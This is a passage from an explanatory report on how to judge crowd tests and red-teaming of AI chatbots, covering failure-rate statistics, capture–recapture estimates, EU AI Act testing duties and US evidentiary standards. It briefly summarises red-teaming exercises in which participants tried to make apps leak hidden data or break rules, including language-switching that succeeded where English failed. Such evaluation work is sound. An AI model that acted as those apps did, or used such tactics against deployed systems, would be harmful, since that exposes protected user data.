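Counting the wrong unit causes similar trouble. Kaur points out that an expert who asks 100 questions, adapting each to the last reply, has made one attempt, not 100. She also examines Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model, in which 4 of 328 prompts drew a response judged harmful. That suggests a true rate between 0.33% and 3.09% of prompts. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many of those were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the rate for individual responses, which are what users receive.

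*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) gives another example from a report on Google's Gemini, in which a model passed a challenge if it succeeded at least once in 5 to 30 attempts, depending on the challenge. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts would pass 23% of the time with five attempts and 79% of the time with 30. The paper also notes that a reported 0% may not mean zero cases if the report gives neither the total nor the rounding, since four failures in 1,000 sessions is 0% to the nearest percent.

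### Estimating how many failures remain

Capture–recapture, a method from ecology, can be used to estimate how many failures testers missed. To estimate how many fish are in a lake, researchers catch some, mark them and put them back. They then make a second catch and see what share of it is marked.

The chain can use two teams of testers that work separately. Suppose the first finds 40 distinct failures and the second finds 30, with 12 in common. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all failures, its own 30 must be 30% of the total:

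estimated total = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

The teams found 58 different failures between them (40 + 30 − 12), so an estimated 42 remain unseen. A version of the formula that corrects for small samples gives a total of 97.

This estimate is usually too low, because some failures are easier to find than others. Suppose Tilia has 40 easy failures, of which each team finds half, and 200 hard ones, of which each team finds a tenth. Each team will find about 40 failures, 20 easy and 20 hard. They will have about 12 in common, 10 of them easy. The formula gives a total of 133, when the truth is 240, because the overlap on easy failures makes the teams look more thorough than they are.

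Other mistakes push the estimate up. If the teams test different subjects, they will have few failures in common however thorough they are. The overlap also shrinks if an analyst doesn't recognise that two reports describe the same failure. False reports also raise the estimate, as *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) explains in a study of computer-checked mathematics. If 10 of the first team's 40 failures and 6 of the second's 30 were false alarms that only one team reported, removing them would lower the estimate from 100 to 30 × 24 / 12 = 60.

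Such estimates are hard to check because the true number is rarely known. When Eick and colleagues introduced the method to software inspection in 1992, they applied it to 13 review sessions without knowing how many defects there were.

### What duplicate reports are good for

*Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2018) applied capture–recapture to 218 app-testing jobs on one of China's largest crowdtesting platforms. An average job had 213 reports but only 26 different bugs, because many reports repeated earlier ones or contained no valid bug. A supplier that advertises the number of reports can therefore make a test look about eight times as productive as it was.

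The repeats are useful, though. Wang and colleagues' system, iSENSE, uses them to decide when to stop testing:

1. It takes reports in the order they arrive and puts them into groups of eight.
2. It treats each group as a new catch and records which bugs appear in it.
3. It estimates the total number of bugs, allowing for some bugs being easier to find and some testers being more skilled.
4. It closes the job once the crowd has found the estimated total and the estimate has stayed the same for two groups in a row.

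In their worked example, six groups contain 12 different bugs. Counting each bug once for every group it appears in gives 22 sightings, and 7 of the bugs appear in only one group. The next sighting therefore has roughly a 7 in 22 chance of being a new bug, so the bugs already found would account for about 68% of sightings. Dividing 12 by 0.68 gives a first estimate of about 18 bugs in total. Adjusting for some bugs being easier to find raises the estimate to 24, which would mean that about half of the bugs have not been found.

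When 10% of a job's reports were in, the five formulas that Wang and colleagues tried typically underestimated the total number of bugs by 29–40%. With 15–20% in, the best formula was still not significantly better than guessing the same total for every job, but its typical error had fallen to 4% by the halfway point. Closing jobs when iSENSE marked them complete would have saved a median of 30% of the reports and still found a median of 100% of the bugs, though results varied and some jobs would have closed too early.

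The "true" totals in this study were the numbers of bugs the crowd had found by the end. They left out any bug that every tester missed, so the errors in the estimates were bound to shrink as reports came in. The study shows that iSENSE can often predict when a crowd will stop finding new bugs, which is useful for controlling costs, but it doesn't show that no bugs are left at that point.

A count of remaining failures also doesn't show how many customers they will affect. Forty failures that only arise with obscure herbal remedies may affect fewer people than one mistake about paracetamol. In *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) therefore estimate the chance that a user meets a failure nobody has seen yet. They divide the number of failures reported exactly once by the number of reports, reasoning that a test that keeps finding one-off failures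 has probably missed many others.

Their formula treats every observation as an encounter with some failure, so dividing by the number of failure reports gives a different estimate from dividing by the number of sessions. Suppose 1,000 sessions produce 50 failure reports, and 10 failures appear exactly once. About 20% of future failure reports (10 / 50) would then describe a failure not seen before, but the chance that a future session meets a new failure is only about 1% (10 / 1,000).

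The estimate that Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas call an upper bound is one only on average. In their simulation of 20 equally common bugs, the estimate from 25 encounters was at least as high as the true figure only 53% of the time. The estimate also requires reports from people who use the system as customers would. If a supplier removes duplicates before delivering the results, every failure will seem to have appeared once. The chain should ask how many testers reported each failure and whether the supplier pays for repeats, since testers may not report repeats they aren't paid for.

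### Singapore's red-teaming challenges

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and Humane Intelligence, a US nonprofit, held a public test of AI models in November and December 2024. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary*, 54 experts from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics and sociology, took part in person, and more than 300 people from seven countries took part online. They looked for cultural stereotypes in four language models, in English and in regional languages, and were told to write as an ordinary, well-meaning user would.

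Workshops before the challenge defined the main kinds of bias in each country. Trained annotators then judged the models' replies using a guide that defined harmful content and covered borderline cases. The challenge collected 1,335 successful cases in half a day. IMDA gives this as about 30 per person, although the average across 54 people is about 25.

The cases are good evidence that the testing found real stereotypes, and that it didn't take hostile users to find them. They don't show how common the stereotypes are, because the summary omits the number of prompts that failed to produce one. IMDA reports that 69.4% of the successes were in regional languages and 30.6% in English, and takes this as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English. But the success rates would be identical if participants also wrote 69.4% of their prompts in regional languages. IMDA acknowledges that participants'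 language skills influenced the split, and describes the findings as "indicative signals".

The scoring affected the results too. IMDA wanted short exchanges that it could turn into automated tests, so participants had an incentive to succeed with a single prompt. That probably helps explain why 86.1% of successes took only one. Participants also had an incentive to cover different kinds of bias, so the number of cases in each category partly reflects the scoring rules.

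IMDA ran a second challenge with the security company Terra Systems in January 2026, as GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) reports. More than 80 participants from 14 countries tried to make simulated apps reveal protected data. Success was much easier to judge than before because each app held a hidden code that a participant either obtained or didn't. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) notes that the same prompt might fail on one try and make an app reveal its data on another. It also describes a participant who needed over an hour to get data from an app in English but succeeded immediately in Khmer. This proves that the app could fail in Khmer, but one person's timings can't show how much weaker Khmer safeguards are in general.

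### The ARIA pilot

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tried to combine several kinds of testing in a pilot called ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI). Five organisations submitted seven AI applications, according to the pilot report by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues. The applications had to discuss a television series without spoilers, plan meals around dietary restrictions, or plan trips. NIST tested them with fixed scripts, with red teamers who tried to make them break their rules, and with "field testers" who used them normally.

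*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that any adult living in the US could join the red-teaming event, and that 457 people enrolled. But the analysis published for NIST in *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) used questionnaire answers from 51 red teamers and 19 field testers. Citing 457 as the number of people behind the scores in that analysis would exaggerate the evidence.

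The red teamers' questionnaire, printed by NIST (2025), included questions about how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked, and how often it was obvious that an application had broken a rule. The first two answers give a success rate, though people's own counts may be unreliable. The third helps in judging how many failures testers might miss.

Seven annotators judged a total of 508 conversations. Four of them made 964 judgements about risks, including whether an application had broken a rule by revealing forbidden information or withholding permitted information. They answered yes 185 times and no 445 times. In the other 334 cases, they couldn't tell or had not reached that question. Yes answers make up 29% of the clear answers but 19% of all judgements. A separate count of "calibrated" judgements had 49 yes and 218 no, or 18% yes.

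These percentages are calculated from judgements, so a conversation that two annotators judged counts twice. They also combine ordinary use with scripted tests and deliberate attacks. None of them is therefore the failure rate that ordinary users would experience.

The pilot also gives some evidence about what users overlook. In field tests of one television application, users' answers about whether it had revealed spoilers produced a risk score of 0 out of 10, while the annotators' score for broken rules was 3.26. Part of the gap may come from annotators also counting permitted information that the application withheld. But users may also have missed spoilers, since someone who hasn't seen a series may not recognise one, just as a customer may not recognise dangerous advice. Greenberg and colleagues warn against ranking the applications by these scores, because the pilot didn't measure the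 scores' uncertainty.

### The sellers' figures

Global App Testing reported 18 "cultural misalignments" and 3 "critical trust-breaking moments" but not the number of conversations, so the counts don't show how common these failures were. The company also doesn't say how many testers reported each problem, so nobody can estimate how many problems it missed.

To support its claim that AI judges and benchmarks miss such problems, Global App Testing would have to run those cheaper methods on the same product and count how many of the 21 problems they found. It also says the test brought the client's launch forward by six weeks, but doesn't explain how it knows when the product would have launched without the test.

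Testlio's figures look more like rates. *Testlio launches LeoCore as AI testing flaws mount* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that 34% of the company's clients found at least one critical or high-severity defect in the first round of testing, but it doesn't give the number of clients or the length of a typical round. The length matters because a client who pays for 500 hours is more likely to find a serious defect than one who pays for 5, even if their products are equally good. Companies that buy testing may also have less reliable software than others, or more reliable software because they take quality seriously.

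Testlio also found that 77% of failures involving AI assistants were serious enough to damage users' trust. This figure doesn't show how often the assistants failed. If testers tried 10,000 prompts, it would be 77% whether 13 answers failed, 10 of them seriously, or 1,300 failed, 1,000 of them seriously. Testlio says it used thousands of real users' prompts, so it presumably knows how many answers failed. That number would be far more useful to the pharmacy chain than the 77%, especially alongside the result for an earlier version of the same assistants or for human staff answering the same questions.

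## What the EU AI Act asks of testing

Even a faultless crowd test can't show that Tilia complies with the law unless the result is relevant to a legal requirement. This is the last of the pharmacy chain's seven premises, and the one sellers explain least.

*You are probably subject to the EU AI Act*, Global App Testing's guide for product teams, makes the boldest claim about the Act. It says the Act requires companies to show that they evaluated their product "with real users in real contexts", and that automated testing alone is "not sufficient evidence".

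Neither statement appears in the Act's provisions on testing. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, and the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the text with the changes marked. Providers have to test some AI systems, but they don't have to involve real users, and the testing provisions don't rule out relying on automated tests. The guide still has a point, because a few of the Act's requirements concern how people understand and supervise a system, which is hard to check without people.

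### Which systems providers have to test

The detailed testing duties apply only to high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first is systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as sorting job applications, scoring credit, deciding school admissions and prioritising emergency patients. The second is AI in products that EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices and lifts. This AI is high-risk if it is the product itself or a safety component, and an outside body must assess the product.

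Tilia may not be high-risk, since Annex III doesn't mention answering customers' questions about painkillers. It could still qualify as a medical device, depending on what the chain intends it to do and on EU device law. If it doesn't, the chain has to tell customers that they are talking to an AI and mark the text so that software can detect its origin, but the Act doesn't specifically require it to test whether the advice is safe. Consumer protection and product safety laws still apply, so dangerous advice could get the chain into legal trouble.

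Global App Testing's guide nevertheless claims that most systems carry "transparency and evaluation obligations that are not optional", whatever their risk category. For chatbots, this is right about transparency but wrong about evaluation. Applause's *EU AI Act*, a July 2026 guide from a rival crowdtesting firm, is more accurate on this point because it says the strict duties apply only to high-risk systems. But its claim that minimal-risk systems face no regulatory burden is slightly overstated, since companies must still take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI.

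### Testing against a threshold set in advance

Article 9 contains the main testing duty. The provider of a high-risk system must look for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in normal use and under foreseeable misuse. It must reduce those risks and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the system, both to choose the right measures and to ensure that the system performs consistently and meets the Act's requirements. The provider has to test before launch, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose.

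A provider therefore has to decide what counts as a pass before it sees the ratings. If Tilia were high-risk, the chain would have to set both its passing mark and the number of objections that fail an answer before the test.

The Act doesn't set a passing mark. A provider might pass a system only if it gives dangerous advice in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations, or it might set a much easier threshold. An authority could object that the threshold doesn't suit the system's purpose, but the Act gives no figure to compare it with.

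Article 9 doesn't specify who or what should do the testing. Procedures "may include" testing in real-world conditions, so real-world testing is optional. For some systems, automated tests may be enough. For example, a panel of the public would add little to a test of software that detects worn lift cables.

Article 14 of the Act, on human oversight, is about the people who supervise a system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, and overrule or stop it. Global App Testing cites the Act's emphasis on human oversight to support its claim, but raters who score answers before launch do none of these things.

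Article 14 is a good reason to test with people, because a provider can hardly know whether supervisors will notice the system's mistakes without showing them some. The provider's technical file must include an assessment of the oversight measures. The tests should use the people who will supervise the system, such as nurses or recruiters, because a general crowd is a poor substitute for them.

The guide's main example is an unnamed fintech company that tested an AI assistant in five European markets. Evaluators found 11 cases in which the assistant's tone shifted from "efficient" to "dismissive", and two in which its answers might have broken local standards on financial guidance. Those two cases could be important, but the standards are separate from the AI Act. The assistant also may not have been high-risk under the Act, since Annex III covers credit scoring and the pricing of life and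 health insurance but not financial chatbots in general.

For a high-risk system, such findings would help identify risks but wouldn't show that the system met a threshold, because the guide gives neither a passing mark nor the number of conversations.

### Whether the rules on data apply to raters

Article 10 requires the data sets that a provider uses to train, validate and test a high-risk system to be "sufficiently representative". Where relevant, they must also have suitable statistical properties regarding the people on whom the system will be used. For a tool that sorts job applications, those people are the applicants. Sellers often advertise the variety of their raters, but varied raters do not make the test data representative. Even if 200 raters perfectly mirrored the adult population, the applications they judged could all come from young men in Berlin.

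Raters' work can still fall under Article 10. The Act defines testing data as data for an independent evaluation that confirms a system's expected performance before launch. Test questions written by raters probably count, as do rater judgements that become the reference answers. The provider then needs suitable practices for collecting and labelling this data, stating what it is supposed to measure, and finding biases and gaps. A careful client would want to know about these practices in a crowd test anyway. But Article 10 doesn't set a minimum number of raters, a qualification or a level of agreement. It also doesn't mention ratings, so applying it to them is an interpretation.

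Testers in the countries where a system will be used can also help the provider meet the requirement that its data take account of the specific setting of use. Under Article 42, the law presumes that a system meets this requirement if the provider trained and tested it on data reflecting that setting. Polish testers, for example, could supply realistic Polish test questions. However, the presumption doesn't cover the other data requirements, and it depends on the training data too.

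A provider that wants to compare results by ethnicity, religion or health must also follow the rules on sensitive personal data. Article 4a permits using such data to detect and correct bias only where strictly necessary and where other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. It also forbids passing the data to other parties, which could complicate working with a crowd supplier. Raters' explicit consent might provide a separate basis under data protection law.

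### Accuracy and results for different groups

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also include, when appropriate, the system's performance for specific groups of people on whom it is meant to be used.

For an AI system that grades exams, these figures could come from experienced teachers who marked the same exams, but not from a general crowd. The breakdown by group would have to cover the students, because the system judges them. A breakdown by the teachers' age and country might help explain their disagreements but wouldn't meet this duty.

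Crowds are better suited to testing robustness, which includes coping with errors and inconsistencies that arise when people interact with the system. Testers misspell words, change their minds halfway through a request and mix two languages in a sentence. The Act also requires resistance to deliberate attacks, but testing this takes security skills most raters don't have.

Article 15 also requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. This suggests that the Act does not treat automated testing as inadequate.

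### Test logs and signed reports

Annex IV lists what a high-risk system's technical file must contain. The provider has to describe its test procedures, test data and metrics, along with any potentially discriminatory effects. The file must also include test logs and "all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons". On a plain reading, a provider that commissioned four crowd tests must include all four reports, not only the best one.

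The Act doesn't define a test log or specify whether the responsible person who signs it should be at the supplier or the provider. A sensible log would contain the test items, the instructions given to raters, every individual rating and the version of the system tested. Global App Testing's announcement of 18 "cultural misalignments" would fall well short of this.

The file must also explain why the performance metrics are appropriate. For ratings of safety, the provider could include a comparison with experts' judgements.

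The provider has to prepare the file before launch and keep it for 10 years afterwards. It should therefore get the raw ratings from the supplier at the time of the test, since the supplier might later delete them or go out of business. The provider also has good reason to check what it reports about the raters, such as that 60 of them were in Poland, because errors could lead to a fine. Applause puts the maximum fine for giving authorities inaccurate or misleading documentation at €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover.

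### Who decides whether the evidence is good enough

For most uses in Annex III, the provider assesses its own system, and no outside body has to approve it before sale. Under the procedure in Annex VI, the provider checks its quality management, examines the technical file against the Act's requirements, and checks that its development process and monitoring plans match the file. It then signs and takes responsibility for a declaration of conformity.

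Under the Act, a provider of recruitment or credit-scoring software has no regulatory approval to wait for. Yet in *Testing AI systems for regulatory compliance*, Global App Testing promises faster regulatory approvals through "audit-ready reports that cut review times by months". The page gives no example of an approval that a report sped up.

Some other cases involve an outside assessor, called a notified body. Providers of biometric systems must use one if they haven't fully applied the relevant official standards. Medical devices and other regulated products follow the assessment procedures in their own laws, which often involve a notified body. This body can ask for more evidence or tests, and if it isn't satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out adequate ones itself. A well-documented crowd test might save time, but neither its seller nor the provider can decide that it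 is sufficient.

Even after a provider has assessed its own system, a national authority can require it to demonstrate that the system complies. The system also needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, which the Act defines as a change that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Ratings of an earlier version may then be weak evidence about the one on sale.

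### When testers have to give informed consent

The Act doesn't regulate most testing before launch, but it does regulate testing in real-world conditions, which it defines as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or other simulated environment. Article 60 sets conditions for testing high-risk systems this way before they go on the market. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*. The 2026 amendment extended it beyond the uses in Annex III to AI in products such as medical devices and toys.

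The provider must submit a test plan to the market surveillance authority in the country where the test will take place. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence. The provider must usually register the test and finish it within six months, though it can extend this by another six. Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The provider must also protect people who are vulnerable because of their age or disability, report serious incidents, and accept liability for damage under existing law.

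Participants, whom the Act calls subjects, must give informed consent before the test, except in some law enforcement tests. Article 61 requires the provider to tell them the test's purpose, its likely length and any inconvenience. The provider must also tell them how to have a decision reversed, whom to contact, and that they can refuse or leave without being disadvantaged. The provider must date and document their consent.

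Whether paid testers are subjects under the Act depends mainly on whether the test is done in real-world conditions. Someone who judges invented job applications on a private website is probably not a subject, since the situation is simulated and nobody's job depends on it. An applicant whose real application goes through the AI tool being tested is clearly a subject. A recruiter who uses the tool to make real decisions probably is too, because the Act's definition covers any natural person who participates in such a test.

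A harder case is a paid tester at home who asks a high-risk health system about her own medicines and may follow its advice. She isn't in a laboratory, and the advice could affect her health. The definition of a subject has no exception for people who are paid, so it is safer to treat her as a subject. This is an interpretation, and no authority appears to have ruled on it.

If paid testers are subjects, their acceptance of a crowd platform's general terms is unlikely to be enough, because they have to consent to the particular test. A supplier that refuses to pay people who withdraw for the work they completed could also have trouble showing that they were free to leave. Participants who withdraw can demand that the provider delete their personal data, so the supplier needs to store that data separately from the test results.

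Therefore, the more literally Global App Testing's phrase "real users in real contexts" describes a test of an unreleased high-risk system, the more likely the client is to need an approved plan and informed consent.

### Dates and official standards

The duties for high-risk systems begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Applause's guide gives the first date as both August 2027 and December 2027, and December is correct. Providers have reason to start early because tests and their records take time to prepare.

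The EU postponed the duties partly because the harmonised standards were late. These are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission checks whether a finished standard accurately reflects the Act and, if it does, has it listed in the EU's Official Journal. A system that follows the standard is then legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

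Digital Policy Alert reports that EN 18286, a quality management standard, became applicable in this way on 14 October 2026. The Estonian standards body EVS describes it as one of the first in a larger set of standards that will also cover risk management, cybersecurity and logging. Companies can use it to show they meet Article 17, which requires written procedures for testing, among other things. But a company can manage its procedures well and still choose the wrong raters and ask them the wrong question. A seller that says its testing follows an EU standard should be able to name the standard and the requirement it covers.

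To finish their work sooner, the standards bodies can skip the final formal vote on a standard if an earlier consultation goes well, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Comments from that consultation then have to wait for the next version. The process has since drawn official criticism, and the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports a request of 27 November for more openness.

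### General-purpose models and outside evaluators

Separate rules apply to providers of general-purpose models, such as the large language model on which Tilia runs. The pharmacy chain doesn't become subject to these rules merely by building a chatbot on someone else's model. The strictest rules are for models with systemic risk, meaning that their advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm.

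The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how these providers can show that they comply, including through evaluations by outside organisations. In June 2026, the European Commission was still developing requirements for how independent and well qualified those organisations should be. That month, its *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to an online workshop on the subject, planned for mid-July.

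The call is for people who have studied models' capabilities and tendencies in depth or tested how well safety measures work, which gives some idea of what experience the Commission considers relevant. Its examples include red teaming; "white-box" evaluations, which examine a model's inner workings; and uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a task, such as a dangerous one. A crowd supplier whose raters score the tone of chatbot replies wouldn't obviously qualify.

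Such a supplier could still contribute, since an uplift study needs participants and an evaluator might recruit them from a panel. But the requirements under discussion apply to the organisation that runs the evaluation, so a large panel wouldn't make up for a lack of expertise in study design.

The Commission can also evaluate general-purpose models itself. It consulted on draft rules for this between 12 March and 9 April 2026, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The rules include procedures for selecting independent experts, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. The June workshop call excluded the requirements for these experts, so a company that qualifies to work for a model's provider won't automatically qualify to work for the Commission.

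### A recruitment tool tested by 200 people

Suppose a company sells a tool that reads job applications and decides whom to shortlist. Annex III of the Act lists this use as high-risk. The Act exempts some minor tasks, but not if the system profiles people, which this tool almost certainly does. The tool is therefore high-risk, and the duties for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027.

Before launch, the company hires a crowd supplier to test the tool with 200 raters, 40 in each of five EU countries. The test uses 400 invented applications, each shown with the tool's decision and a short explanation. Every rater judges 10 applications, so each application gets five ratings. The raters find 92% of the decisions reasonable.

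| Duty | What the test contributes | What the company must add |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Problems that raters notice, such as the tool misreading a local vocational certificate | Metrics and thresholds set before the test; a study of foreseeable misuse; a judgement on the remaining risk |
| Data (Article 10) | Possibly some test data, but nothing about the training data | Data that represent real applicants; checks for bias and gaps |
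| Information for employers (Article 13) | A first sign of whether the explanations are clear | Tests with recruiters; figures for accuracy, including for groups of applicants where appropriate |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Very little, unless the raters are recruiters | A trial of whether recruiters notice and overrule the tool's mistakes |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Opinions on whether decisions look reasonable | A sound measure of accuracy; tests with unusual applications; security tests |
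| Technical file (Article 11 and Annex IV) | One report, with its logs | Dates and signatures; all other test reports; the rest of the file |
| Accessibility (Article 16) | Problems found by any disabled raters | Tests with disabled users; checks against EU accessibility rules |
| Automatic logging, quality management, registration and monitoring after launch | Nothing | All of it |

The tool could also be discriminating despite the 92% figure. Suppose it shortlists 30% of men but only 24% of equally qualified women. Each decision may look reasonable on its own, because most rejected applications have some weakness that a rater could accept as a reason. The discrimination becomes visible only when someone compares the two rates.

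If half of the 400 applications are from women, a standard statistical test has only about a 27% chance of detecting this gap. For an 80% chance, the company would need about 850 applications from each sex. It can run the applications through the tool and count the results without using raters. It could also submit each application twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's, and see whether the decision changes. Automated testing would be much better evidence of a gap than raters' opinions.

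The company does need people to test oversight. It could give recruiters a set of decisions in which the tool has wrongly rejected some strong candidates, then count how many of these rejections they overrule. Forty recruiters who will use the tool would be more informative here than 200 members of the public.

Measuring accuracy is harder, because people may disagree about who deserves an interview. The company could compare the tool's decisions with those of several experienced recruiters who don't see its output. But if the recruiters favour men, a tool that copies them will score well, so the company would also need the comparison between men and women.

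The company might also want to try the tool on real applicants before launch. That would be a real-world test, which already requires an approved plan, even though the other high-risk duties don't start until December 2027. Applicants would have to consent, and some might fear they would lose the job by refusing. The company would therefore need to offer those who refuse an ordinary hiring process, and have a recruiter who can reverse the tool's rejections before the job is filled.

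## What gives a crowd test weight with auditors, US regulators and courts

A buyer, auditor or judge may have to decide how far to trust the pharmacy chain's crowd test without having used Tilia. The test's value as evidence depends on how different its results would have been if Tilia were dangerous.

### How much a clean result should change a reader's mind

Statisticians express this as a likelihood ratio:

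likelihood ratio = chance of this result if the claim is true / chance of this result if the claim is false

A ratio of 1 means the result was equally likely whether or not the claim is true, so the reader has learned nothing about the claim. With any other ratio, the reader multiplies the odds they would have given before the test by the ratio. For someone who thought the claim was 50% likely, a ratio of 9 raises the odds from 1 to 1 to 9 to 1, or 90%.

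Suppose Tilia could be either of two versions. The safe one never gives dangerous advice. The dangerous one gives it in 5% of conversations about blood thinners and never on other topics. Conversations about blood thinners make up 2% of customers' conversations. Testers hold 100 conversations and report no failures. They never raise false alarms, so the safe version is certain to produce this result.

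| Test with no reported failures | Chance of this result with the dangerous version | Likelihood ratio | Confidence that Tilia is safe, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 typical conversations; testers notice every failure | 90% | 1.1 | 52% |
| 100 conversations about blood thinners; testers notice every failure | 0.6% | 169 | 99% |
| The same, but testers notice half of the failures | 8% | 13 | 93% |
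| The same, but testers notice one failure in ten | 61% | 1.7 | 62% |

Passing the first test means very little, because the dangerous version would pass it nine times out of ten. The last test has the right questions, but its raters miss nearly all the bad answers. Raters in Hosking and colleagues' study did about as badly, marking at most 9% of the factual errors in authoritative texts.

The ratio also depends on which danger the reader has in mind. If the dangerous version failed in only 0.5% of conversations about blood thinners, even the best test in the table would have a ratio of 1.7.

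The chain can't know these chances exactly, but it can estimate them by planting dangerous replies or testing a deliberately dangerous chatbot. If the raters pass 94% of Tilia's answers and 92% of the dangerous chatbot's, the 94% is almost no evidence that Tilia is safe.

### Three bodies that already judge such evidence

US courts have a similar rule for surveys. In a 1992 trademark case, ConAgra v. Hormel, a federal court wrote that a study without a control "must be significantly discounted". A control shows how people would have answered anyway. If 40% of people misunderstand an advertisement and 20% misunderstand a harmless version of it, the advertisement accounts for about half the confusion.

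The case appears in the *Reference Guide on Survey Research* (Diamond, Kugler and Druckman, 2025), a chapter of the courts' manual on scientific evidence. The manual's fourth edition came out on 31 December 2025. The law firm Dechert expects courts to consult it when they decide whether to admit such evidence, but federal judges don't have to follow its advice.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, judges tests when companies use them in advertising. Its *Decision and Order* against IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software, forbids the company to advertise the software's accuracy or lack of bias without "competent and reliable testing". Its *Decision and Order* against Workado, from August 2025, sets a similar rule for a tool that detects AI-written text. The commissioners approved both orders unanimously, the first under Lina Khan and the second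 under Andrew Ferguson, so the approach continued after a change of leadership. Both orders are settlements and bind only the company named, but they show what evidence the agency considers good enough.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical software, including AI that marks possible tumours on scans. For this kind of software, its guidance favours studies in which several clinicians read the same cases with and without the AI.

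| | FTC orders | Survey guide for courts | FDA reader studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Workado must explain why its test data suit the expected uses | Define the target population and explain how the sample differs from it | Cases should resemble the intended patients, and readers the intended users |
| Qualifications | "Qualified persons" must conduct and evaluate the test | Respondents must belong to the relevant population; the expert in charge needs training in survey methods | The study describes the clinicians' training and experience |
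| Blinding | No specific rule, but the testing must be objective | Where possible, hide the sponsor and purpose from respondents and interviewers | Readers don't know the correct diagnosis |
| Exclusions | Keep records of how the company processed test data, and any evidence against its claim | Report the rules for removing people, and share the removed people's data | The protocol sets the rules for including and excluding cases |
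| Analysis fixed in advance | No requirement, but Workado must keep its protocols and any changes to them | Encouraged but not required | Expected, in a written statistical plan |

None of the three sets a minimum number of raters or a level of agreement that would make a test acceptable.

### Asking the right people about the right cases

Workado advertised that its AI detector was 98% accurate. According to CyberScoop's *Workado settles with FTC over allegations it inflated its AI detectors’ capabilities*, the FTC's complaint said that the underlying model, which Workado had not built, had been trained only on academic writing. In its developers' tests on other kinds of text, it recognised AI-written passages 53.2% of the time. Workado's customers wanted to check all kinds of writing, so a good result on academic text couldn't support the advertisement. The pharmacy chain would make the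 same mistake if it tested Tilia on hay fever and advertised its advice on medicines in general.

An FTC official said Workado's tool "did no better than a coin toss". Whether that is fair depends on how often the tool also flagged human writing. If it flagged 53% of both AI and human text, the likelihood ratio of a flag would be 1, so a flag would be no evidence of AI writing. If it flagged only 5% of human text, a flag would be almost 11 times as likely for AI text as for human text, which is useful evidence. Workado now has to keep its confusion matrices, which are tables that show both kinds of error.

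The IntelliVision order requires records of both the number of images in a test and the number of different people in those images. A report on a crowd test should likewise give both the number of ratings and the number of raters.

Courts care most about whether a survey asked the right people. Kwan Software Engineering v. Foray Technologies concerned whether a company had misled buyers of software for handling digital evidence. The survey's respondents used photographs in their police work but had no influence over buying the software. Diamond and colleagues cite the case for the rule that courts should exclude a survey if its respondents don't substantially resemble the relevant population. By that standard, testing a recruitment tool on a crowd of app testers wouldn't show that recruiters understand it.

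A crowd test can carry weight even if its raters come from an opt-in panel. Most consumer surveys in US trademark and false-advertising cases now use professionally managed online panels. Courts have often accepted volunteer samples because companies rely on them for important decisions, but this shows only that such samples are customary, not that they are accurate. A better reason to accept them is that these cases rarely need precise figures. If a court wants to know whether about 20% or about 40% of buyers are confused, an error of six percentage points may not matter, but it would matter a great deal for a claim that Tilia fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations.

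Courts are stricter about polls that anyone can join. In Merisant v. McNeil Nutritionals (2007), a court excluded an AOL "instant poll". Diamond and colleagues note that a large number of responses can't correct the bias that arises when people choose to take part because of the topic.

For online surveys, they also expect checks for fraud and inattention, but don't require a particular one. One such check asks people which products they have bought from a list that includes some that don't exist. In National Financial Partners v. Paycom (2015), a court questioned a survey partly because the expert seemed not to have read the written answers, which included "cool" and "LOL".

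The person who presents a survey also has to understand it. In Munchkin v. Playtex (2012), a court excluded a survey because the expert didn't know how the panel had been selected, how the survey was run or how the results were weighted. A pharmacy chain that buys a finished report from a supplier could easily lack the same knowledge.

### Several clinicians, the same cases

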